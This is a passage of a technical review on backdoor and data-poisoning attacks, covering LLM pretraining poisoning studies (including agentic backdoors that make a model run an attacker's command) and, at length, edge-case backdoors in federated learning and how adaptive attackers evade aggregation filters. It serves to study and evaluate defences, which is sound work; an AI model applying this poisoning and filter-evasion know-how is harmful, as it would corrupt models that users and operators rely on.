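Language models allow comparisons over a much wider range of sizes, though the experiments described for them so far use centralised training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to implant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

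The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest's. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's formula, which depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

The result's implications for model size are less clear, because Souly and colleagues increased clean text in proportion to the number of parameters. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, while more clean text might weaken the backdoor, so the two effects could cancel out. To check this, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. In a separate fine-tuning test on an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. If clean data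 has so little effect, model size probably does too, at least for a backdoor this simple.

Two fine-tuning studies also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the attacker taught models to reply "Sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger. As the number of poisoned examples rose, the rate of such replies followed a similar trend in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the 161 training runs that *SilentCall* (2026) describes, all on one model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% backdoor accuracy, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. This threshold is higher than 250, so the near-constant number is not the same for every behaviour or training method.

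#### A test with the amount of data fixed

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, separated the effect of model size from that of data quantity by training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts.

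With a trigger that could occur in ordinary requests, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rates were much lower, rising from 2.1% to 10.5%. Model size and the choice of trigger therefore had similarly large effects here.

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a backdoor during later clean training, which may explain the difference from the gibberish experiments. They measured success after that training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured it during and at the end of pretraining. If so, size matters more for how long a backdoor lasts than for whether a model can learn it. That would be important in federated learning, where honest clients keep training the model after an attack.

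#### Backdoors without overparameterisation

None of these pretrained language models was overparameterised. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter. In the experiments with fixed data, the ratio was 25 for the largest model and about 167 for the smallest. Models with so few parameters for their data cannot reproduce all of it exactly, yet they still learned backdoors.

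Memorisation capacity is a better explanation. Even a model without the capacity to fit all its training data can learn an attacker's response to a phrase that never appears in the clean data, because those data don't constrain how it responds to that phrase. Learning this response barely affects how well the model fits the clean data. Shrinking a model until it is no longer overparameterised would therefore not make it safe.

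### Rarity and heterogeneity as causes

Wang and colleagues found that the rarity of edge-case examples in honest clients' data affects the attack even when the model, and so its capacity, stays the same. They first gave all the edge-case examples to the attacker, then gave honest clients half of them and finally 90%, with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack became less effective as honest clients held more of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when they held half.

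Rarity also makes poison harder to remove without losing useful data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, showed this for overall accuracy in a form of linear regression where the learner caps the influence of extreme examples at some level τ. Lowering the cap limits the poison's influence but discards more information from rare clean examples. In a simple case of their formula, the lost information adds an error of 1/τ and the poison adds ετ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The total is smallest when τ = 1/√ε. With 1% poison, the best cap is 10 and the error is 0.2, half of which comes from discarding clean information. This trade-off remains even when the examples vastly outnumber the parameters, so spare capacity does not explain it.

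Still, rarity and capacity partly overlap as causes. Whether the spam filter's third dimension is unused depends on the emails as much as on the classifier. If honest users start sending legitimate and spam emails that contain the character, in all combinations with the other features, the data fill all three dimensions and the spare capacity disappears, even though the filter still has three weights. Likewise, honest clients that hold the target inputs with correct labels reduce the model's room for a backdoor.

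Heterogeneity explains less convincingly why models can hold backdoors, since centrally trained models hold them too. It mainly affects whether hostile updates stand out from honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues found that honest gradients became more alike in wider networks.

The evidence suggests that having many parameters is only part of why high-capacity models are vulnerable. A backdoor requires some room to change the target predictions without harming the others, but even models that cannot fit all their data have this room. Beyond that minimum, larger models often learn or retain backdoors more easily, though the amount of poisoning and the rarity of the target also have strong effects.

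### Restricting capacity as a defence

The simplest way to restrict capacity is to use a smaller model, but this lowers main-task accuracy. Regularisation keeps the model the same size but limits how its parameters can be used. Hostile clients may ignore a penalty during local training, so the server can enforce regularisation only on what it controls, for instance by shrinking the shared model's weights after each round.

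Pruning is more selective. The defender runs clean data through the network and removes units that stay inactive. In the spam filter, this would remove the third feature and the backdoor with it. Like the defence by Fenaux and colleagues, pruning needs clean data, and Wang and colleagues point out that the data must represent all clients. If edge-case inputs activate the same units as common inputs, pruning may leave the backdoor in place. If they activate separate units, pruning may remove what the model learned from honest clients with unusual data.

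A server can also restrict which changes clients can make. Low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models, keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 trainable parameters. The server can enforce this limit by accepting only the adapter's parameters.

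But a backdoor may need very little rank. In the construction behind Theorem 1, the change to the layer has rank at most m, the number of backdoor inputs, because only m columns of the matrix E are non-zero. If a trigger adds the same new direction to every activation vector, a change of rank 1 can shift the layer's output equally for all of them. A rank limit can therefore reduce how many independent backdoors fit in a layer, but it cannot guarantee that there are none. The same problem affects any method that confines updates to a subspace, unless the defender can show that the subspace contains no direction useful for a backdoor.

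### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test would vary capacity, rarity, heterogeneity and regularisation independently in one federated system. It would hold constant the number of hostile clients, the number of poisoned examples and the length of hostile updates relative to honest ones. It would also retune the attack for each setting, since an attack designed for a large model might fail on a small one simply because it was badly tuned.

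The models should range from ones too small to fit the clean data to ones with ample spare capacity. Researchers could estimate each model's memorisation capacity instead of relying on its parameter count. They would add several groups of rare inputs to the clean data, give each group a random label, and count how many groups the model can learn before its main-task accuracy falls by, say, half a point. Central training would suit this step because the measurement wouldn't depend on getting an attack past a server. If two models of different sizes can learn the same number of groups and are equally easy to backdoor, spare capacity explains the vulnerability better than size does.

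For each model, researchers would then change how many honest clients hold correctly labelled target inputs. Separately, they would vary how evenly the other data are spread among clients and how strongly the server and honest clients regularise the model. They would need to keep the target inputs out of the heterogeneity test, because spreading all the data more evenly would also make those inputs less rare for honest clients.

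The experiment also needs a parallel run in which one honest client holds equally rare inputs that the clean model gets wrong, but with correct labels. If a small model resists the backdoor but learns these examples, restricting capacity offers real protection. If it learns neither, the restriction works by keeping the model from learning rare data, which makes it less accurate for honest clients whose data is unusual.

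If capacity and rarity interact as the linear example suggests, larger models should be much easier to backdoor than smaller ones when no honest client holds the target inputs, and the difference should shrink as more honest clients hold them.

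## Do backdoors survive robust aggregation in experiments?

Backdoors on rare inputs have survived clipping, medians and most other aggregation rules in experiments where the attacker took part in many rounds. Clipping has usually stopped backdoors on common inputs and backdoors from attackers who took part only once. Rules that reject unusual updates stop some persistent attackers, but they also reject updates from honest clients with unusual data.

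### The edge-case experiments

Wang and colleagues tested edge-case backdoors on five tasks in simulated federated systems. The table lists each system's size and the backdoor the attacker tried to plant.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from Swedish church records | 1 |
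| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

Wang and colleagues found that hostile clients could plant these backdoors when they made up 0.5 to 1% of all clients. When hostile clients took part less often, the backdoor took longer to appear, but it still appeared with enough training. Training started from models that already worked fairly well, such as a CIFAR-10 classifier with 78% accuracy, and in most tests only the attacker held any of the rare inputs.

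They then compared defences on the CIFAR-10, EMNIST and tweet tasks, with one hostile client in every tenth round. This made 1% of the updates hostile on CIFAR-10 and tweets, and 0.33% on EMNIST.

A model-poisoning attacker trained the backdoor into its model while keeping that model close to the server's. After some tuning, this attack got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median rule RFA and weak noise. Krum helped the attacker because whenever it selected the attacker's update, that update replaced the shared model without needing to be scaled.

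Data poisoning was less successful. The attacker ran ordinary training on a mixture of clean and mislabelled examples, which usually produced long updates. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum rejected these updates and the backdoor failed. On tweets, the attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Clipping and RFA did not stop it, probably because they reduce a malicious update's influence without removing it, so the attacker can plant the backdoor gradually.

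The trimmed mean resisted the attacks better than Krum or RFA. In a further test on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy took about 1,500 rounds to reach 35%, roughly three times as long as usual. Stopping training sooner would have left a weaker backdoor.

The attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled rare inputs, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of these inputs. This may be partly because only five of the 200 clients in the CIFAR-10 test shared that half, so about 77% of rounds would have included none of the five.

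### How small shifts add up

A backdoor triggered by rare inputs can survive robust aggregation because its updates lie within the spread of honest clients' updates, and the small errors that a robust rule allows add up over many rounds.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rule lets a hostile client move the model by at most 0.05 per round, and that the nearest backdoored model is at a distance of 4. The model can then reach it in 80 rounds if there is a hostile client in every round, or in about 800 if there is one in every tenth round.

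This assumes that honest training doesn't undo any of the shift, but it will undo part of it if honest clients hold examples of the target inputs. If it undoes 2% of the accumulated shift per round, the shift levels off at 2.5, where the amount undone equals the 0.05 added each round, and the model never reaches the backdoor. If it undoes only 1% per round, the shift can grow towards 5, and the model reaches the backdoor after about 160 rounds. Whether the aggregation rule prevents the backdoor therefore depends on the honest clients' data.

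For an edge-case backdoor, this correction is close to zero.

#### Common and rare targets under the same bound

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) compared common and rare targets under the same kind of clipping. One system had 3,383 clients with handwritten digits and sampled 30 per round. The other had 100 clients with CIFAR-10 images and sampled 40. The common targets were ordinary sevens and green cars, and the rare ones were European-style sevens and Southwest planes. The attacker knew the clipping bound and could use any of three attacks designed to work within it.

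Under a suitable bound, a hostile client that took part only once could not plant a backdoor, even on rare targets. When the client took part in every round, backdoor accuracy stayed below 10% throughout training on common targets, but on rare targets it reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for CIFAR-10.

Other results from the same experiments support the explanation that honest data corrects backdoors on common inputs. Without clipping, an attacker could plant a backdoor on common or rare digits in a single round. Honest training removed most of the common-digit backdoor within a few rounds, but the rare-digit one lasted at least 200. When the attacker added an artificial pattern to common inputs, which made them rare, backdoor accuracy under clipping rose by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for CIFAR-10. The models could also learn the attacker's label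 for images of random noise almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

Lycklama and colleagues conclude that these attacks exploit a large network's ability to memorise rare examples, which it needs to classify them correctly. A server could tighten the bound on update length until rare backdoors failed, but the model would then struggle to learn honest clients' rare data. They found that a bound of 1.5 times the median update length stopped the common backdoors without slowing training.

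That protection also has a limit, because backdoors can work on common digits when enough clients are hostile. Backdoor accuracy on these digits stayed near zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were hostile, but exceeded 50% when 26.7% were.

### What filtering costs honest clients

A distance-based filter cannot distinguish an update that is unusual because it was trained on wrong labels from one that is unusual because it was trained on rare images. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled Southwest images and gave the attacker Southwest images labelled as trucks. They then counted how often the filter accepted each client's update.

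Krum never selected the attacker or any of the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum occasionally selected these honest clients, but only when several took part in the same round, probably because clients with similar unusual data can be one another's nearest neighbours.

Noise had a similar drawback. Enough of it removed the backdoor but also made the model less accurate on all inputs, and accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

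Wang and colleagues measured unfairness by dividing the model's accuracy on the worst-served client's data by its accuracy on the best-served client's data. A ratio of 1, known as accuracy parity, means the model is equally accurate for every client. If the model is 90% accurate for one client and 45% accurate for another, the ratio is at most 0.5.

In one experiment, CIFAR-10 was split evenly at random among 90 clients, and one honest client was given 588 extra, correctly labelled images of planes from the airline WOW. The attacker poisoned its data with images of planes from another airline, Southwest, for 50 rounds. Krum kept backdoor accuracy low but also rejected the honest client, so the model did badly on WOW planes and the ratio fell. Without Krum, the ratio was higher but the attacker planted its backdoor.

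This set-up made the honest client unusually easy to spot. An even split gives each client about 556 images, so more than half of this client's data were WOW planes, while the other clients' data were nearly alike. If clients' data varied more, both this client and the attacker would stand out less.

Filtering can also weaken security. Krum rejects the honest clients whose data would correct an edge-case backdoor, so if a stealthier attacker gets past the filter, the accepted updates may contain nothing to counteract the backdoor.

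### Defences compared under the same conditions

Wang and colleagues had designed the attack they tested. Dao and colleagues later included edge-case backdoors in a benchmark with other attacks. They made 10% of clients hostile and sampled clients at random for 300 rounds. In the edge-case tests the attackers poisoned only their data and did not know which defence the server used.

The table shows backdoor accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of figures are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the last column is the highest value in any round on CIFAR-10.

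| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Handwriting | CIFAR-10, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.6 | 91.6 | 50.5 |
| Norm clipping | 46.8 | 93.8 | 51.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 50.7 | 88.5 | 99.5 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 54.0 | 96.5 | 78.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3 | 93.0 | 79.6 |
| Krum | 32.5 | 96.5 | 48.5 |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Clipping made almost no difference, and on CIFAR-10 both kinds of median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than plain averaging. Krum helped on CIFAR-10 but not on the handwriting data. The best results came from the robust learning rate, which reverses the change to any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction, but it was unstable on CIFAR-10, where backdoor accuracy reached 100% in at least one round.

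One-off attacks with scaled updates gave very different results. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 99.4% with plain averaging, 0.8% with the trimmed mean and 0% with clipping, but still 49.8% with the median and 75.8% with Krum. Several hostile clients had sent similar scaled updates in the same round, and Krum treats closeness between updates as a sign that they are honest.

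#### Detecting most hostile updates may not be enough

Dao and colleagues also tested methods that try to identify hostile clients and exclude them. They gave Multi-Krum the exact number of hostile updates in each round, which a real server would not know. It caught 83.5% of the edge-case updates on CIFAR-10, yet backdoor accuracy was still 35.4%, compared with 46.6% under plain averaging. (The paper's discussion puts the figure below 20%, but its table of results gives 35.4%.)

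BackdoorIndicator, which checks how clients' models behave on a separate task planted by the server, caught 99.2% of malicious clients. However, about six out of seven clients it flagged were honest, and backdoor accuracy was still 24.4%. Some of that 24.4% may not come from the backdoor, since a clean model might also mistake some Southwest planes for trucks. Experiments need to report how often a clean model makes this mistake to show how much of the error the attacker caused.

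A similar problem affects the most successful triggers in the benchmark. One attack that optimises its trigger against the current model reached 100% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every defence in the table except the robust learning rate, where it averaged 60.8%. But Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could fool the model on up to 60% of test images before any poisoning. Much of their success therefore comes from adversarial examples, which aggregation rules are not designed to prevent.

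#### Patch triggers from attackers who do not adapt

Filters do better against simple patches. In November 2026 experiments, Lian and colleagues made four of 100 clients hostile and sampled ten clients per round. The hostile clients trained on the patch without shaping their updates to get past a defence.

The experiments included Multi-Krum, clipping with noise, and two newer methods. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset, here 100 images. The table gives percentages at the end of the attack, with all four hostile clients using the whole trigger.

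| Defence | Backdoor, clothing images | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Main task, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with noise | 66.2 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
| FLAME | 1.7 | 27.7 | 81.5 |
| FLTrust | 2.7 | 20.6 | 86.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.4 | 9.4 | 84.5 |

These results show that filters can greatly weaken a patch backdoor without destroying main-task accuracy. They do not cover edge-case inputs or attackers who adapt. FLAME did much worse in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, where it caught only 7% of edge-case updates and backdoor accuracy was 58%.

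Lian and colleagues also tried to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models after training, again using 100 clean images. Neither pruning inactive units nor continuing to train on clean data removed the backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, lowered backdoor accuracy to between 12 and 58%, but also lowered main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. It does not suit edge-case backdoors, which have no trigger.

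### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong or weak depending on whether the attacker takes it into account. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) demonstrated this in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*. In their experiments, hostile clients taught a photograph classifier to give handwritten digits a chosen label. Multi-Krum and FLAME caught most of the hostile updates when these clients trained in the ordinary way. When they instead kept their models close to ones trained on clean data, backdoor accuracy reached nearly 100% against both defences.

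The paper proposes a defence called BNGuard, which checks the average and variance of the signals in an early layer of each client's model. Unusual training images change these statistics even when the model's parameters look normal. BNGuard worked well against the attack in the paper's tests. It works only on networks that use batch normalisation, a common technique that records these statistics, and it might also flag honest clients with unusual images.

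*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) tested seven defences against an attacker who controlled four of 20 clients and adjusted both the trigger and a small share of the weights that mattered least to the main task. The attack evaded three methods that try to clean the shared model. It also evaded the robust learning rate, because it altered so few weights that the clients' agreement on update directions barely changed. The certified method CRFL could stop the attack in most rounds, but only with enough noise to reduce main-task accuracy by nearly half.

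Bulyan, the rule by El Mhamdi and colleagues, took longer to defeat than the others. The server set it to withstand four hostile clients. The table gives results for different actual numbers of hostile clients, as percentages after 100 rounds. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Hostile clients out of 20 | Main task, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, Tiny-ImageNet |
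|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.3 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 61.0 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 56.8 | 88.9 | 100.0 |

Bulyan failed to stop the backdoor with four hostile clients, even though the server had allowed for four. Its theoretical guarantee limits attackers' leeway in each round but does not rule out a backdoor. Bulyan did stop the backdoor with two hostile clients, which is 10% of the total and probably a far larger share than a large phone network would contain. Fang and Chen conclude that "there is no panacea" and recommend Bulyan or CRFL where some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

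Tests that use only patches also leave out natural-looking triggers. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used image-editing software to add sunglasses to photographs of faces, then had hostile clients train the model to give those faces the wrong hair colour. In a second task they added a small blue symbol above stop signs. With about 10 to 20% of clients hostile, the backdoors achieved high accuracy against the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FilterFL, a recent defence that tries to isolate what each update adds to the model. The attackers kept their updates close to the shared model, and did much better than attackers who did not try to.

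Rarity matters most when attackers are few. The share of attackers here was high, which may explain why the backdoor worked even though sunglasses are common. Lycklama and colleagues had also found that many attackers working together could plant a backdoor on common inputs.

#### Defences from 2026

The newest defences have better reported results, but fewer researchers have had time to attack them. FAROS, an adaptive filter by Hu and colleagues, is designed for an attacker who varies the balance between a strong backdoor and a stealthy one. In tests that included the edge-case attack, it achieved lower backdoor accuracy than earlier methods. It assumes that most of the clients the server samples in each round are honest.

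*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes FedTether, an aggregation rule for networks of small connected devices with heterogeneous data. The paper leaves adaptive and colluding attackers to future research. Its results are therefore most comparable with those of Multi-Krum and FLAME before anyone had designed attacks to evade them.

### How often a hostile client takes part

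Many experiments give attackers more opportunities than they would have in a large deployment. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a system of 100 clients that samples ten per round. A particular client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. To have at least four hostile clients in 99% of rounds, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100.

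One study retested six backdoor attacks, including the edge-case attack, with random sampling and 1 to 10% of clients hostile. The attackers could not scale up their updates, and some clients had slow devices or unreliable connections. Backdoor accuracy was less stable and varied more between datasets than in idealised tests. Several attacks lost their effect or clearly damaged the main task, even though the server used plain averaging with no defence.

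This is good evidence that published attack figures often overstate the risk. However, Chen and colleagues also found that only three of 14 federated learning platforms offered a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan. Many real systems may therefore have little protection other than hostile clients being rare.

The share of hostile clients strongly affects how often an attacker can take part. If 0.01% of clients are hostile, as Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning, a server that samples 30 clients per round would pick a hostile one roughly once every 333 rounds. The rare-digit backdoor that took 75 rounds in the tests by Lycklama and colleagues would then need about 25,000 rounds, and honest training might erase it between attacks. In a network of 20 hospitals that all take part in every round, one hostile hospital could attack every time.

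### What evaluation would settle the matter

Existing tests disagree largely because they vary the attacker, the target and the share of hostile clients all at once. In a decisive evaluation, researchers would first tune every defence to the same main-task accuracy, since a rule can appear safe simply because it slows all learning. They would then fix the settings and give the defences to an independent team with time to design attacks against them. The team should try common inputs, patches, natural-looking triggers and edge-case inputs.

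Researchers should repeat the attacks with the share of hostile clients ranging from 0.01% to about 20%, under both random sampling and full participation. Each run should continue until backdoor accuracy stops rising, then for several hundred rounds of honest training to test whether the backdoor fades. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 attack studies they reviewed reported no honest-only rounds after the attack. They recommend recording how many attackers took part in each round and how many of their updates the defence accepted. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results over the last tenth of training instead of only the final round, because backdoor accuracy can fluctuate widely.

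The evaluation also needs two comparisons that most experiments lack. The first uses an unattacked model to measure how often the target inputs receive the attacker's label by mistake. The second, as in the experiment proposed for capacity, uses honest clients with equally rare inputs to test whether the model can still learn from those clients.

A defence would pass if backdoor accuracy stayed close to the unattacked model's error rate and the model still learned the honest clients' rare inputs. The result would hold up to the largest share of hostile clients at which the defence met both conditions. Wang and colleagues' view that robustness and fairness conflict would gain strong support if every defence that blocked edge-case backdoors also stopped the model from learning honest rare data. A single defence that met both conditions against a well-informed attacker would show that the conflict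 is avoidable at that share of hostile clients.

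## Do the hardness results rule out certificates?

Wang and colleagues based their doubts about certification on Theorem 1 and on two propositions about how hard it is to find a backdoor in a finished model. Cryptographers have since proved much stronger results about finding backdoors. Whether any of this rules out certificates depends on what the defender is trying to do:

- Detecting means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, or whether a particular input activates one.
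- Removing means turning a model that may contain a backdoor into one that is safe to use.
- Preventing means training in a way that keeps the backdoor out.
- Certifying means proving that a prediction would be the same whatever a limited attacker had done.

A defender may be able to do one of these but not the others. For example, a server can certify a prediction without knowing whether anyone attacked.

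### From adversarial examples to certificates

Wang and colleagues argue from Theorem 1 that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. They conclude that certifying robustness to backdoors is also at least as hard as certifying it to adversarial examples.

This is correct for one kind of certificate. By Theorem 1, if a perturbation of length ε fools the network on one input, then changing one layer's weights by at most ε/s plants a backdoor on that input, where s is the smallest singular value. So if someone proves that no weight change of length r or less can plant that backdoor while preserving the clean outputs, then no perturbation of length rs or less can fool the network on that input, because it would yield a weight change that the proof excludes. If s is 0.5 and r is 0.2, no perturbation of length 0.1 or less can fool the network there.

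A federated certificate, by contrast, covers only the models that hostile clients can cause training to produce, which may be far fewer than all nearby models. In an extreme case, a server could publish a pretrained network and ignore every update. No number of hostile clients could then change a prediction, so every prediction would be certified, even if the network had adversarial examples everywhere.

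That server learns nothing from its clients. Voting does learn from them, and its certificates can also hold when small changes to the input cause errors. In the earlier example with 50 groups, the label "plane" was certified against any 11 hostile clients. A tiny change to the photograph might still make all 50 models mislabel it. The certificate would remain valid because it covers changes to the clients, not to the photograph.

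#### What adversarial certificates can do

Even where the comparison holds, "at least as hard" would rule out certificates only if nobody could certify robustness to adversarial examples. Limited certificates of this kind exist, and Wang and colleagues cite a paper on them at this point, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018).

A common method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes a vote among the network's answers. If the winning label has a share a of the votes and the runner-up has a share b, no perturbation shorter than

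(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(a) is the value that a standard Gaussian number falls below with probability a. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius is about 0.32. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it covers overparameterised ones.

As of 2026, such certificates still cover only changes of a stated kind and size. Adding more noise can extend the certified radius but makes the network less accurate, and each prediction requires running the network many times. A few certificates, such as the 2026 differential-privacy certificates for centralised training, also cover poisoned training data.

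However, certified robustness to adversarial examples does not guarantee safety from backdoors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers throughout the region around a chosen input. Nearly all the noisy copies that smoothing makes of that input then receive the attacker's label, so smoothing certifies a wrong answer. The region can contain so little of the data that overall accuracy barely changes.

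### What the 3-SAT proof shows

Proposition 1 is about detecting backdoors in a finished network f when the defender also has a reference function g that gives the correct output for every input. The defender must check whether f and g agree on every input whose n coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

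Their proof starts from one such problem, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". They construct a network that gives a positive output for some input exactly when such a setting exists.

Take the single clause "A or not B or C". The network has inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first layer computes

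ReLU(2x₁ − 1), ReLU(1 − 2x₂) and ReLU(2x₃ − 1)

Each of these is 1 if the matching part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds them and caps the total at 1 using two more ReLU units, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z for z from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for larger z. The output is 0 when A is false, B is true and C is false, and 1 for the other seven combinations.

With m clauses, the network adds the m capped totals, subtracts m − 1 and applies ReLU again. The output is 1 for a combination that satisfies every clause and 0 for any other, because failing even one clause keeps the sum of the totals at or below m − 1. Fractional inputs can't produce a positive output when the clauses have no solution, because rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1 (with 0.5 rounded up) never turns a positive output into zero. The reference function g is zero everywhere, so f differs from g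 somewhere exactly when the clauses have a solution.

#### What follows from NP-hardness

If P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time method can give the right answer for every network. But this concerns the worst case, and networks built from logic puzzles may be much harder to check than trained ones. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier NP-hardness proof used a similar strategy. That proof comes from the paper that introduced Reluplex, a program for verifying properties of neural networks. The same paper therefore verifies particular networks and proves that the general problem is hard.

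Researchers used to estimate how long the worst cases take by combining reductions like this one with a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. The reduction would have given the same kind of bound for checking networks. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponential bound therefore no longer follows. P versus NP is still open, and running times below exponential can still be impractical. For instance, 2^√n is already 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 10,000.

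Proposition 1 does make one kind of certificate unlikely, a general proof that a model contains no backdoor. A single input where f and g differ is enough to prove that they differ, but proving that they agree everywhere amounts to proving that a list of clauses has no solution. If every network that matched its reference had a short, quickly checkable proof of the match, then every unsolvable list of clauses would have such a proof too. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

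A certificate can still be useful if it covers only some cases. A server that uses voting can leave close votes uncertified, and it doesn't have to compare a network with a reference function.

The proposition also defines a backdoor differently from these certificates. It treats any disagreement with the correct output as a backdoor, so even an honestly trained model has one if it makes a single ordinary mistake. Federated certificates don't count mistakes that clean training would also have produced. Checking for backdoors under the proposition's definition would require the correct output for every input, and a defender who could calculate that would not need the network.

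### Backdoors that gradient search misses

Proposition 2 is about a more specific way of detecting backdoors, in which a defender starts from some input and uses gradients to search for one where the model and the reference function disagree. Wang and colleagues claim that this search will almost certainly fail if the disagreement is confined to a tiny region.

Their example uses two functions with a single ReLU unit each. Let x̄ be the average of an input's n coordinates, which are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The functions are

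f(x) = ReLU(x̄ − 1) and g(x) = ReLU(x̄ − ½)

The average cannot exceed 1, so f is zero everywhere. The function g is positive only where the average is above ½. Elsewhere both functions and their gradients are zero, so they provide no information about which direction to search.

In the preprint's proof, Wang and colleagues state that the region where the average is at least ½ has probability at most e^(−n/2). This is wrong because the region contains half of all inputs. Replacing every coordinate x with 1 − x turns an average above ½ into one below it, so the two sides are equally likely. A search starting from a random input would land in the region half the time.

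The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average exceeds ½ by at least t:

P(x̄ ≥ ½ + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The region in the proof has t = 0, which gives a bound of 1. The printed bound of e^(−n/2) corresponds to t = ½, where the average would have to be exactly 1.

A threshold of ¾ repairs the proof, because t is then ¼ and the probability is at most e^(−n/8). For a 784-pixel MNIST image, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The functions still differ when every coordinate is 1, but by ¼ instead of ½. The conference version by Wang and colleagues calls the region "vanishingly small" instead of exponentially small and leaves the proof to a supplement. The repaired proof supports both descriptions, while a threshold of ½ would support neither.

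#### How much the repaired result shows

The repaired proposition shows that gradient search can fail, but a defender may have other options. In this example, a defender who can read the parameters can see that raising every coordinate to 1 makes g positive. The difficulty comes from limiting the defender to outputs and gradients at the points it tries.

The result also fits edge-case backdoors less well than it seems to. One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues questioned whether the rare inputs in the experiments had exponentially small probability, and another questioned the assumption that data are spread evenly. Wang and colleagues estimated that the Swedish digits have a much lower probability density than MNIST digits, but a large region of low density can still have substantial total probability.

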